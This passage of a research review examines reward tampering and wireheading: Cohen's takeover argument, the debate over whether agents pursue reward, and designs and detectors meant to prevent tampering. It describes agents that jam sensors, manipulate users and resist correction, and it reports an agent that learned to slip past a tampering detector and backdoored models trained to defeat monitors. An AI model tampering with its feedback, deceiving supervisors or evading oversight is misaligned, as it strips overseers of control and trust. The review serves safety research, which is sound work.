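2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will run a test when the answer is worth the cost. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, and thinks that it might be safe for that reason.
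3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably does have such a bias, since "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games.
4. Experiments are cheap. They are not cheap for a short-sighted agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward. An agent that cares only about what happens inside a sealed room, and can't affect anything outside while it operates, might have no such option.
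6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. The opponent here is humanity.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will try to control what the camera records, and the last two imply that this would be lethal to people. The agent can always reduce the risk that something will interrupt its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the paper's companion article in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference among the things it would guard against. Each further precaution uses energy that people also need. Cohen rejects the suggestion that the agent might edit its own memory and do nothing more, because someone would notice and switch it off, so the plan would earn little reward.

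Tethering does not protect against this. The proximal model correctly describes where the reward comes from, and a tethered model has to respect evidence like the slip of paper. Better feedback therefore leads the agent to give up the belief its designers were relying on sooner. An agent that held on to false, reward-friendly beliefs about the screen would be safer than one that checked them.

One possible fix is to stage the paper trick during training and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen points out that the proximal model can still fit the evidence if it is amended slightly to say that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such amendments might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and Cohen would like someone to study that. Cohen and colleagues also discuss making agents short-sighted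 or risk-averse, training them to imitate people, and their worries about each approach.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

All of this assumes an agent that chooses actions to get reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training is unlikely to produce one. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward. Turner thinks reward is better described as a "cognition-updater", an event that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, training strengthens whatever was going on in the robot at the time, which probably concerned rubbish. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so it has no evident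 reason to grab it.

Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward doesn't show that they will want it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the bin stands in a blue room, training also favours agents that end up near blue walls, yet nobody expects the robot to value blue walls. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people treat that as their purpose. A robot that already values tidy rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

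Turner concedes that AIXI maximises reward, but doubts that any real trained system approaches AIXI in the limit. Turner also concedes that an agent that happens to think about reward while earning it may come to value reward more. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model, although Turner originally expected the main lessons to apply more widely. A commenter on a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objects that tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, maximises reward directly, and that systems like AlphaGo combine it with learned habits. The objection is relevant to any agent that plans by adding up the reward its world model predicts. The earlier essay also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to keep anyone from changing its values, in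 which case people would lose control of the button whether or not the AI valued reward.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must learn what counts as success in each game, and it can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. That observation is reward in the sense his argument needs, and the agent can interfere with it. Cohen thinks evolution trains slowly and clumsily. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could simulate such novelties in advance and correct the policy for them.

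I find the video-game case less decisive than Cohen does.

A player can learn the aim of a game from its score and still not count a doctored score as a win. Cohen says that the two camps sometimes describe the same thing in different words. Where others say that a program just wants to win at chess, he says that it believes reward comes from winning, and that such a belief needs an enormous built-in bias to persist. Much of the dispute depends on this last claim, which is his third assumption.

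Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in an online exchange with Turner. He agreed that reinforcement learners don't by definition seize control of their reward, but argued that no feedback can penalise an agent for doing so. An accurate model of whatever delivers the reward will always predict the reward at least as well as a model of the task does, so training doesn't favour the model of the task. Turner replied that agents don't sort through hypotheses about reward in this way, and that the timing of rewards matters as well as their content. If an agent comes to value diamonds before it learns about its training, there may be almost nothing left to make it value reward. Demski doubted, with low confidence, that the order matters so much in neural networks.

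In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two and discusses agents that do have a world model. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which excludes all other desires. He suggests that nearly all people have at most the weak kind. He expects the same of artificial agents, because when an unexpected reward arrives, the learning rule credits whatever the agent has in mind at that moment. Sometimes that will be the reward itself, but often it will be food, a friend or a clean floor. A weak drive has to compete with the agent's other desires, so Byrnes hopes that a cautious design could keep it from doing catastrophic harm.

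Several details affect how strong the drive becomes. If credit goes mainly to what came slightly before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much of it. The learning rule may also favour simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, which in the office could mean the clean image over the clean floor. Byrnes calls another effect "finders keepers". A child learns early that sweets predict a certain reward, so the reward stops being a surprise. When the child later learns that certain signals in the brain predict it equally well, there is no prediction error left to learn from, so the idea of those signals never becomes attractive in itself.

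This protection lasts only while the first predictor keeps working. Suppose the office robot's value function predicts reward from clean floors, and the robot accidentally covers its lens while the floor is filthy. It expects almost no reward but receives many points. The surprise restarts the learning, and the robot could easily credit the covered lens for the points. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. A robot that foresees the effect of the tape, and leaves the lens clear because it values clean floors, never receives the unexpected reward.

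## Designs that define the goal over a learned world model

A robot that values clean floors gains nothing by taping over its camera, but designers can't count on training to produce such a robot. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the preference into the agent. In most of their proposals, the agent treats its observations as evidence about the state of the world, then scores the state it infers instead of the raw image or the reward number. Its world model must still be tied to sensory feedback, because it will score the wrong state if its inference is wrong. The design also gives the agent a goal that a false image doesn't satisfy, which tying the model to feedback doesn't do by itself.

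### Utility calculated from the model

In 2012 Hibbard proposed calculating an outcome's worth, or utility, in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from what the model contains. After a history $h$, its score is

$$\sum_s P(s \mid h)\, u(s)$$

where $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability the model gives to the state $s$, and $u(s)$ is how good that state is.

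Hibbard argued from small examples that an agent built this way would leave the delusion box alone. An invented office example shows why. Every hour, someone spills coffee in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and a robot has time to mop only one. It gets a point if both floors are clean at the end of the hour, and a human cleaner then removes any remaining spill. With a clear lens, the robot sees the spill, mops the right room and earns 8 points in an eight-hour shift. With a photograph of clean floors taped over the lens, it has to guess the room, so it expects only 4. A robot that scored its camera images instead of the state of the floors would get all 8 points from the photograph without mopping.

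Blinding the camera is harmful here because the robot needs to see to do its job. If the robot had finished work for the day, the photograph would do no harm, but the robot wouldn't gain anything from it either.

The calculation assumes that the robot's model distinguishes the photograph from the floor. If the model equated the floor with the camera image, it would predict clean floors behind the tape, and the robot would expect 8 points. Sensory feedback can correct that mistake if the photograph sometimes falls off and the coffee is still there. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard showed only how the method works in specific cases. Later researchers have tried to state the conditions it needs.

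### Scoring plans with the present reward function

A related design scores each plan with the agent's current reward function. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a box inside the agent that observes what is happening and issues rewards. An agent that wants a high number from the box has a reason to break into it, however well the designers defend it. If the agent instead predicts the outcome of each plan and feeds the prediction to the box as it is now, the box gives the plan to break in a low score, because the predicted outcome is a dirty floor and a broken box.

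With $U$ for the function now in the box, $U'$ for whatever function the plan leaves there, and $h$ for the history that results, the two agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U'(h)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[U(h)].$$

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described an agent that maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(h)]$ and called it an observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that an advanced agent can defeat one defence of its reward after another, yet loses its motive to do so when designers have it maximise $\mathbb{E}[U(h)]$ instead of reward.

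The switch removes the motive to rewrite the reward function, but not necessarily the motive to feed it misleading observations. Dewey's function $U$ scores a history of observations and actions, not the state of the world. If $U$ only counts images of a clean room, a robot that covers its lens with a photograph of one still gets a full score. To give the robot a lower score, $U$ has to take into account that the robot put the photograph there.

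Designers can rarely write down $U$ in full, so Dewey also allowed the agent to learn it. The essay *value learners and wireheading* explains the rule. The agent has a probability for each of several possible utility functions and updates these probabilities as its history grows. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The essay's example is a drone that can bring you a sandwich either at work or at home. Suppose the drone thinks you are equally likely to want either, and that the right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Delivering without asking has an expected value of 0.5. Asking first has an expected value of nearly 1, because the drone will then judge its delivery by a better-informed estimate of what you want.

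The same rule can reward manipulation. Suppose home is so far away that the drone would probably run out of battery, and its learning rule treats any message from your phone as true. The drone could borrow the phone and text itself "work". Given the resulting history $h$, $P(U \mid h)$ favours delivering to work, which is easier. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) names this kind of interference and looks for designs that avoid it. Armstrong found a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but warned that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind.

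### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies Armstrong's principle to an agent that learns from an ordinary reward signal. The agent acts, and the world enters a state $s$. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent's sensor may alter this reward, so the agent receives a possibly different number $r$, which it uses as evidence about $u^*$.

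The agent needs two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is its forecast of the number it will receive in state $s$, including the effect of any damage to the sensor. $C(u)$ is its probability that $u$ is the true utility function. It can use $C$ to calculate $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that does only this values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. After receiving $r$, it rules out every utility function that would have given the state any other score. It therefore always concludes that the state was worth $r$, so it prefers actions that bring a high $r$.

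In the chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true rule, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a rule under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both rules. The agent can also jam its sensor so that it always reads 1.

| Plan | Value without the constraint | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|
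| Reach the neutral position, leave the sensor alone | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, jam the sensor at 1 | 1 | No |

Without a constraint, the agent loses on purpose and jams the sensor. It then treats the resulting reward of 1 as proof that losing was the aim of the game. This is motivated reasoning carried out through action, because the agent updates correctly on evidence that it produced to support the conclusion it wanted.

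The constraint permits an action only if the two sets of beliefs agree about every state the action might lead to:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad\text{for every } r.$$

If the agent loses with the sensor jammed, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the plan is out. Everitt and Hutter compare the principle to looking for milk in a fridge. Your decision to open the door shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, though what you see there should. Under the constraint, the agent's value for an action reduces to

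$$\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

and the reward has dropped out. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't gain by planning to receive misleading ones.

The method is attractive partly because designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading. The constraint still allows some tampering. For example, a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because both rules predict 0 there, but the jamming gains the agent nothing.

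In a toy test with 20 states, Everitt and Hutter gave each agent a choice of ways to distort its reward. The ordinary agent always chose the distortion that showed the maximum reward. The constrained agent usually had only undistorted states to choose from.

The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely a real system must meet that condition. The method requires tethering, because the constraint depends on forecasts that reward has not distorted. If reward had trained $B$ to ignore the jammed sensor, the two sets of beliefs might agree, and the constraint would then permit the plan.

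### Rocks, diamonds and causal diagrams

Causal influence diagrams let designers look for a motive to tamper before they build the agent. Everitt and colleagues draw a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward it tries to maximise and a circle for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a motive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path shows only that the motive is possible, because an arrow may stand for an influence too weak to matter.

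They apply the method to an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Its designers want only diamonds there. Two tiles hold the reward function's settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each is either +1 or −1. Stepping on a tile flips its setting. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects them.

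An ordinary agent with perfect planning flips the diamond setting so that both objects earn points, then collects everything. In the diagram, a path runs from its action through the future settings to its future reward.

#### Tampering with the reward function

One remedy is to judge all future states by the current settings, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At time $k$, the agent stops maximising the first sum below and maximises the second, where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings at time $t$:

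$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Flipping a tile no longer raises the score, because the agent doesn't use the new settings to evaluate its plan. But the agent may still care about its settings. If it wants rocks now, it can foresee that it will start removing them once the user corrects it, so it walks around the user, though it leaves the tiles alone. Everitt and colleagues can also remove this motive by having the agent plan as if it would keep following its current settings even if they changed. That agent neither avoids nor seeks out the user.

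An agent that avoids changes to its reward function protects a good function from accidents, while an agent that ignores changes lets people fix a bad one. But an agent that ignores changes also doesn't prepare for them, so it might push the diamonds somewhere it can't retrieve them and only then learn that it should have collected them.

The result assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If people can read them, the agent might edit them to look more cooperative.

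Another remedy is for the agent to work out which reward function the user intends. For example, it can predict what the settings would have been if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid, an agent that knows how the user behaves can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by rewriting the settings, because that doesn't change what would have happened under the harmless policy. It may still seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force.

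#### Tampering with the input

A sound reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the visible part of the goal area. Standing on a special tile adds a picture of a diamond to the agent's view, as if the agent had taped it to the lens. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to fill all four squares with pictures and walk to the goal area.

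Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help, because the pictures fool that function. Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to give the reward function the agent's whole history as input, including its actions. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, then there is a history-based reward function that rewards only that way of acting. In the grid, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. This proves that a solution exists, but anyone who could write such a function could program the steps directly instead.

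The other remedy is a belief-based reward, which follows Hibbard's proposal. A predictive model summarises the agent's history in an internal belief state, and the reward function scores that state. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it can add any pictures, and it can later clear its view by trying to add a fifth picture. To predict what the agent will then see, the model has to track where the real diamonds are. Prediction error can therefore keep the belief accurate even while the pictures cover the lens.

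This argument may fail for the dirt in the cupboard, because training a model to predict observations only pushes it to represent what some future observation could reveal. If nobody ever opens the cupboard, the model can omit the dirt without making a wrong prediction, and a reward function computed from the model then can't take the dirt into account.

Belief-based reward also gives an agent a new motive to interfere with learning. Changing the predictive model changes what its internal states mean, so the reward function may assign them the wrong rewards. An agent that foresees this may try to protect its current model from further training, and would then lose the correction that tethering provides. Everitt and colleagues again propose an agent that plans as if its model would stay the same, which removes its motive to influence later versions. The reward function still has to assign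 the right rewards to the states of each new version.

### When the reward can't be checked

All these designs do better when the agent can tell which of its evidence to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what happens when it can't. In their model every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

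$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is whatever distortion applies in that state. One example is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor shows the maximum there, although nobody wants the robot in the shower.

If rewards can be distorted in any way, an agent can't learn which ones are true. It can't tell whether a high reward in the shower or for baking a cake is false. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret (the most true reward it could lose compared with the best possible behaviour) is then at least half that of the worst possible agent.

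They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of distorted states, making good states plentiful and removing traps. Even then, an agent that uses reward only as evidence about true reward can fail almost completely. In the worlds they constructed, its average loss per step can approach $1 - 1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and 1 is the maximum reward, so with 25 states the loss can approach 0.96. The agent knows that some states show misleading rewards but not which ones, so it picks the observed reward value that seems the best sign of high true reward. If a distorted state shows that value, the agent goes there and stays.

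This is consistent with Everitt and Hutter's result because their agent faces an easier problem. It knows when an action would jam its sensor, and they assume that only the agent's deliberate actions distort the sensor. The shower robot may short-circuit its sensor by accident and never find out. The constraint on beliefs addresses wireheading that the agent foresees, but it doesn't help the agent detect a fault that is missing from its world model.

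The difficulty comes from what Everitt and colleagues call self-observing states, whose reward the agent learns only while it is in them. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a corrupted sensor. Visiting more often produces more of the same readings, and an agent with a single channel has nothing to compare them with.

Their solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in another. Suppose there are two places, a shower and a kitchen, and the agent knows that at most one distorts its readings. In both places, it gets readings that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both places would have to be distorting the readings, so the agent can be certain that the values are right. With ordinary feedback, it would see only the shower's reading in the shower and the kitchen's reading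 in the kitchen. Readings of 0 and 1 would leave three possibilities: both places are worth 0, both are worth 1, or the readings are right.

The agent was lucky that the two places agreed, since it couldn't have settled a disagreement. The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ states distort the feedback. The agent eventually learns to act well if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, which is enough for a majority vote. With one possible bad state, observing each reward from three states is enough.

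Some kinds of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate an incident after the robot is back in a laboratory where its sensors work. Stories describe events far from where the agent hears them. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly provide information about nearby states. The theorem also depends on the limit $q$ being right. If most of the states from which the agent can observe a reward give the same false value, a majority vote will select that value.

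When cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest a form of quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward passes a threshold instead of seeking the highest. This helps if good states greatly outnumber distorted ones. Under their assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are distorted, the average loss stays below about 0.06. In their test on a small grid with one corrupt tile, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but received a true reward of only 0.01, while agents that chose at random averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs.

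### Testing decoupled feedback

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about a second, drawn separately from the same policy. The supervisor approves or disapproves of the second action, taking its long-term effects into account, and training then makes that action more or less likely.

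A small calculation shows how decoupled approval removes the gain from tampering. Suppose the supervisor gives mopping 1 and taping 0, the robot picks each half the time, and taping adds 10 to whatever score comes back. With ordinary approval, the robot asks about the action it takes, so mopping gets 1 and taping gets 10. With decoupled approval, the robot is taping half the time whichever action it asks about, so the scores average $1 + 5 = 6$ for mopping and $0 + 5 = 5$ for taping, and mopping keeps its lead of 1.

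The general proof works in the same way. If $k$ is the action in the question, $\delta(s,k)$ the honest approval and $c$ the bonus from tampering, the expected change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The bonus depends on the action taken, and the agent draws the question independently of that action. The term containing $c$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[c]$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, and that average is always zero.

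The proof requires the bonus to be the same for every question. If tape added 10 points only to questions about taping, those questions would average 5 and questions about mopping would average 1, so the robot would learn to tape. An agent that selectively deceived its supervisor could produce such a bonus.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering when the feedback was off by more than a set amount.

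| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

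Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while a policy gradient adjusts the policy directly. Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The approval agents were short-sighted, so they tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The agent trained on the true reward had no incentive to move the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly how often an agent knocks them by accident.

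These results came from two training runs per agent. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge long-term effects without that training.

The tampering detector did worst, although it had caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not encountered before. When the agent trained against the detector, it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on past tampering may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance once its output is part of the reward.

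### Finding the goal inside the model

Hibbard's method requires connecting the goal to a learned model, which has no variable labelled "floor". If the model is a neural network, its state is a long list of numbers. Everitt and Hutter count the difficulty of making this connection among the method's main drawbacks. Hibbard proposed that designers write a specification and have the agent match it to structures in its learned model. This relies on assumptions about the environment, so it won't work in every conceivable world, but Hibbard argued that people know enough about the physical world to make such assumptions.

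A poor match could bring wireheading back. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this could happen to an agent that has to recognise humans to learn what they want, if its recogniser is merely decent by statistical standards. The office robot has the same weakness. Its recogniser might label 99% of ordinary floors correctly and still fail, because the robot searches for the plan with the highest score, and that search favours whatever the recogniser overrates, such as a floor covered with a glossy poster of a floor.

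They also describe an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well the agent is doing. If the planning part becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the part that forms beliefs. They admit that real agents don't divide so neatly. As with the experience machine, an agent gains nothing from being fooled if it judges plans by what its present model predicts the floor will be like, and not by what it will later believe.

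An agent whose goal is to satisfy people might change their preferences, even if it has a perfect recogniser and correctly treats those preferences as the standard of success. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want only the drug. Accurate beliefs don't prevent this, because the agent correctly predicts that the drugged people will be satisfied.

#### When every measurement may be false

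The majority vote among feedback sources fails if the agent can corrupt them all. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model's own knowledge could expose such corruption. They hope that a network that can predict false measurements also internally represents what really happened.

One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and then three measurements are taken: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already overridden the shine reading and the printout, so all three measurements indicate a diamond although the vault doesn't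 contain one.

Roger and colleagues start with a model that accurately predicts the measurements, including the false ones. They also have a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some are wrong. The task is to train a detector that separates real diamonds from fakes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set. This is hard because a detector for whether the measurements indicate a diamond fits the trusted set just as well as a detector for the diamond itself.

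Their score is the chance that the detector ranks a random real case above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. Training on the true answers made the diamond task easy, so the model could learn to tell the cases apart. The unsolved part was finding the right distinction without those answers.

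Later researchers looked for unusual activity inside the network. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". The detectors were given only easy Alice questions and then had to flag the Bob prompts among harder questions. Some did very well on arithmetic, but on the other tasks every average score for Llama 3.1 8B was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

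Johnston and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier version of the test, which used only the two names. A detector could score well by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". When they added more names and tested the detector on names it wasn't trained on, its scores fell on most tasks, often by a lot.

These tests use fixed examples of bad behaviour, whereas an agent in training can change its behaviour to evade a detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to that situation by testing language models that contain backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. One model's training had also penalised any visible difference between its internal activity on triggered and normal inputs, which weakened every detector that relied on that activity. A new attribution-based method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on backdoored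 models at different points in training. It has not yet been tested on an agent that earns more reward by evading it, which is the kind of test that Uesato and colleagues' detector failed.

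## Separate learning signals for beliefs and for desires

The designs in the previous section need a world model that reward has not distorted. Steven Byrnes gives the most direct argument for training that model on a separate signal. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he imagines redesigning the human brain so that one rule trains all of it. Whenever something very bad happens, the rule adjusts connections throughout the brain to make it less likely to happen again in similar situations.

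Byrnes applies the rule to an example in which Ned is camping in the outback and a scuttling noise wakes him. He opens his eyes and sees a huge spider charging at him. The rule makes Ned less keen to camp there again, as its designer wanted. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. The rule makes all three changes because each would have spared Ned the fright, but only the first keeps him away from spiders.

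Byrnes takes the remedy from Abram Demski, who divides a learning agent into an "instrumental" part that reward trains and an "epistemic" part that reward must not train. In the terms used here, the policy and value function are instrumental, and the world model is epistemic.

Parts of a brain may need different learning signals even when no beliefs are involved. A young songbird has to choose which notes to sing and whether to practise or look for food. The part of its brain that chooses notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that schedules practice needs the reverse, because a bird that sings badly has the most to gain from practising. Byrnes cites research from 2011 as evidence that the two areas receive different signals.

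### A worker who expects a raise

An invented example shows how much the choice of signal matters. A worker gives probability $p$ to finding a raise on the next monthly payslip. It starts at 50%, but the employer has no plans to give one. Let $o$ be 1 if the payslip shows a raise and 0 if it doesn't. A tethered worker learns from the sensory prediction error, $o - p$:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.3\,(o - p)$$

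Each payslip without a raise removes 30% of the remaining hope.

Now suppose that reward trains the belief instead. Looking forward to the raise is worth 1 point a month, and the disappointment on payday costs 0.4. Hoping therefore earns $g = 0.6$ on balance, and training strengthens it as it would any rewarding habit:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.3\,g\,(1 - p)$$

The payslip affects this worker's belief only through how much pain it causes. A third worker learns from the sensory error at the full rate, but reward also affects the update, at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

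| What trains the belief | Start | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory error | 50% | 35% | 25% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Reward | 50% | 59% | 66% | 77% | 85% | 100% |
| Sensory error and a little reward | 50% | 38% | 30% | 22% | 19% | 17% |

Suppose a raise is worth 10 points and looking for another job is worth 1.5. Waiting for the raise is then worth $10p$. The tethered worker starts looking after the fourth payslip, when waiting is worth 1.2, but still wants the raise as much as ever. The other two workers wait forever. In the mixed case, some error remains however much evidence arrives, because each month the pleasure of hoping raises $p$ by as much as the payslip lowers it.

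Reward can also remove a false belief. If payday were more painful than hoping was pleasant, the second worker would learn to stop hoping. But the same training would remove a true belief that layoffs were coming, if that belief was unpleasant enough.

### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes thinks that real brains avoid Ned's problem because the main reward signal trains only some of their parts. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction. Some higher-level sensory areas seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, good or bad, which would keep Ned looking out for spiders. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main reward, seem to do almost no learning. If that reward trained them, they could learn to inflate it. The amygdala and other regions that help the brainstem and hypothalamus assess a situation seem to have their own training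 signals.

In a brain built this way, beliefs and desires can conflict. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge is safe and turning back anyway. Even so, he says that if he could edit his brain, he would not let reward control his senses, because he wants an accurate picture of the world.

Desires need some contact with the world too. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes entirely from outside the agent's beliefs, and the agent predicts it using only those beliefs. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests that the brain's reward combines beliefs with information from outside them. Suppose you think of eating a salty cracker. A learned part of the brain predicts that this plan will bring salt. The brainstem and hypothalamus receive information about the body's salt level directly from the body, not from the world model. If salt is low, they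 send a positive reward for the thought.

Byrnes calls such rewards partially grounded. In a simplified form, the reward for the thought is

$$r = n\,q$$

where $q$ is the learned prediction that the plan will bring salt and $n$ is the body's need for it, which is negative when the body has too much. Believing that you need salt doesn't change $n$. The prediction $q$ has no such protection, and if reward trained it, it would creep upwards whenever salt was low. In Byrnes's account it has its own training signal, which compares the prediction with what followed.

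Rewarding thoughts need not encourage daydreaming. Byrnes suggests that the brain rewards an idea as it forms and withdraws the reward if the person drops it, so an idle fantasy brings no net reward. For the worker whose beliefs follow reward, this would make $g$ zero. The worker's hope of a raise would stop growing, but it would stay at 50% because nothing in that worker's learning rule responds to the missing raise.

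He thinks partial grounding could be useful in AI. An advanced agent may need many reward signals a second to steer its thinking, while true feedback, such as a person's judgement, is rare and expensive. A fully learned reward is easy to supply but only as good as the model that produces it. A partly grounded reward falls between the two.

### Evidence for two kinds of prediction error

Reward learning can miss part of how the world is arranged, as a classic animal experiment shows. An animal learns that a sound predicts food, and the experimenter then presents a light together with the sound. The animal usually fails to learn that the light also predicts food, because the sound already predicts it and leaves no reward prediction error. *Where learning paths meet* (Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, 2026) contrasts this with experiments in which people or animals learn patterns without any reward.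 In those experiments, adding a new cue to one that already predicts an event can improve learning about the new cue. Learning how the world is arranged therefore seems to continue when reward learning stops.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is best known for carrying reward prediction errors to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. *A corticostriatal learning mechanism linking excess striatal dopamine and auditory hallucinations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Buck and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which dopamine also carries sensory prediction errors. Reward errors go to the ventral striatum, where they change how much the animal values its options, while sensory errors go to a sensory region of the dorsal striatum, where they change what the animal expects to perceive.

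They checked the model against earlier recordings from mice. When mice smelled a new odour that came with a reward, dopamine in the sensory region responded to the odour, but less as the odour became familiar. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded first to the reward and later to the odour that predicted it. In another experiment, mice listened for a faint tone. Hearing a tone on one trial reduced the sensory region's response to the stimulus on the next, as it should if the mouse had come to expect a tone. The ventral striatum showed no significant effect of this kind.

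When experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the sensory region, the mice more often reported tones that weren't there. The effect built up over the session, which suggests the extra dopamine was changing learned expectations rather than simply triggering a response.

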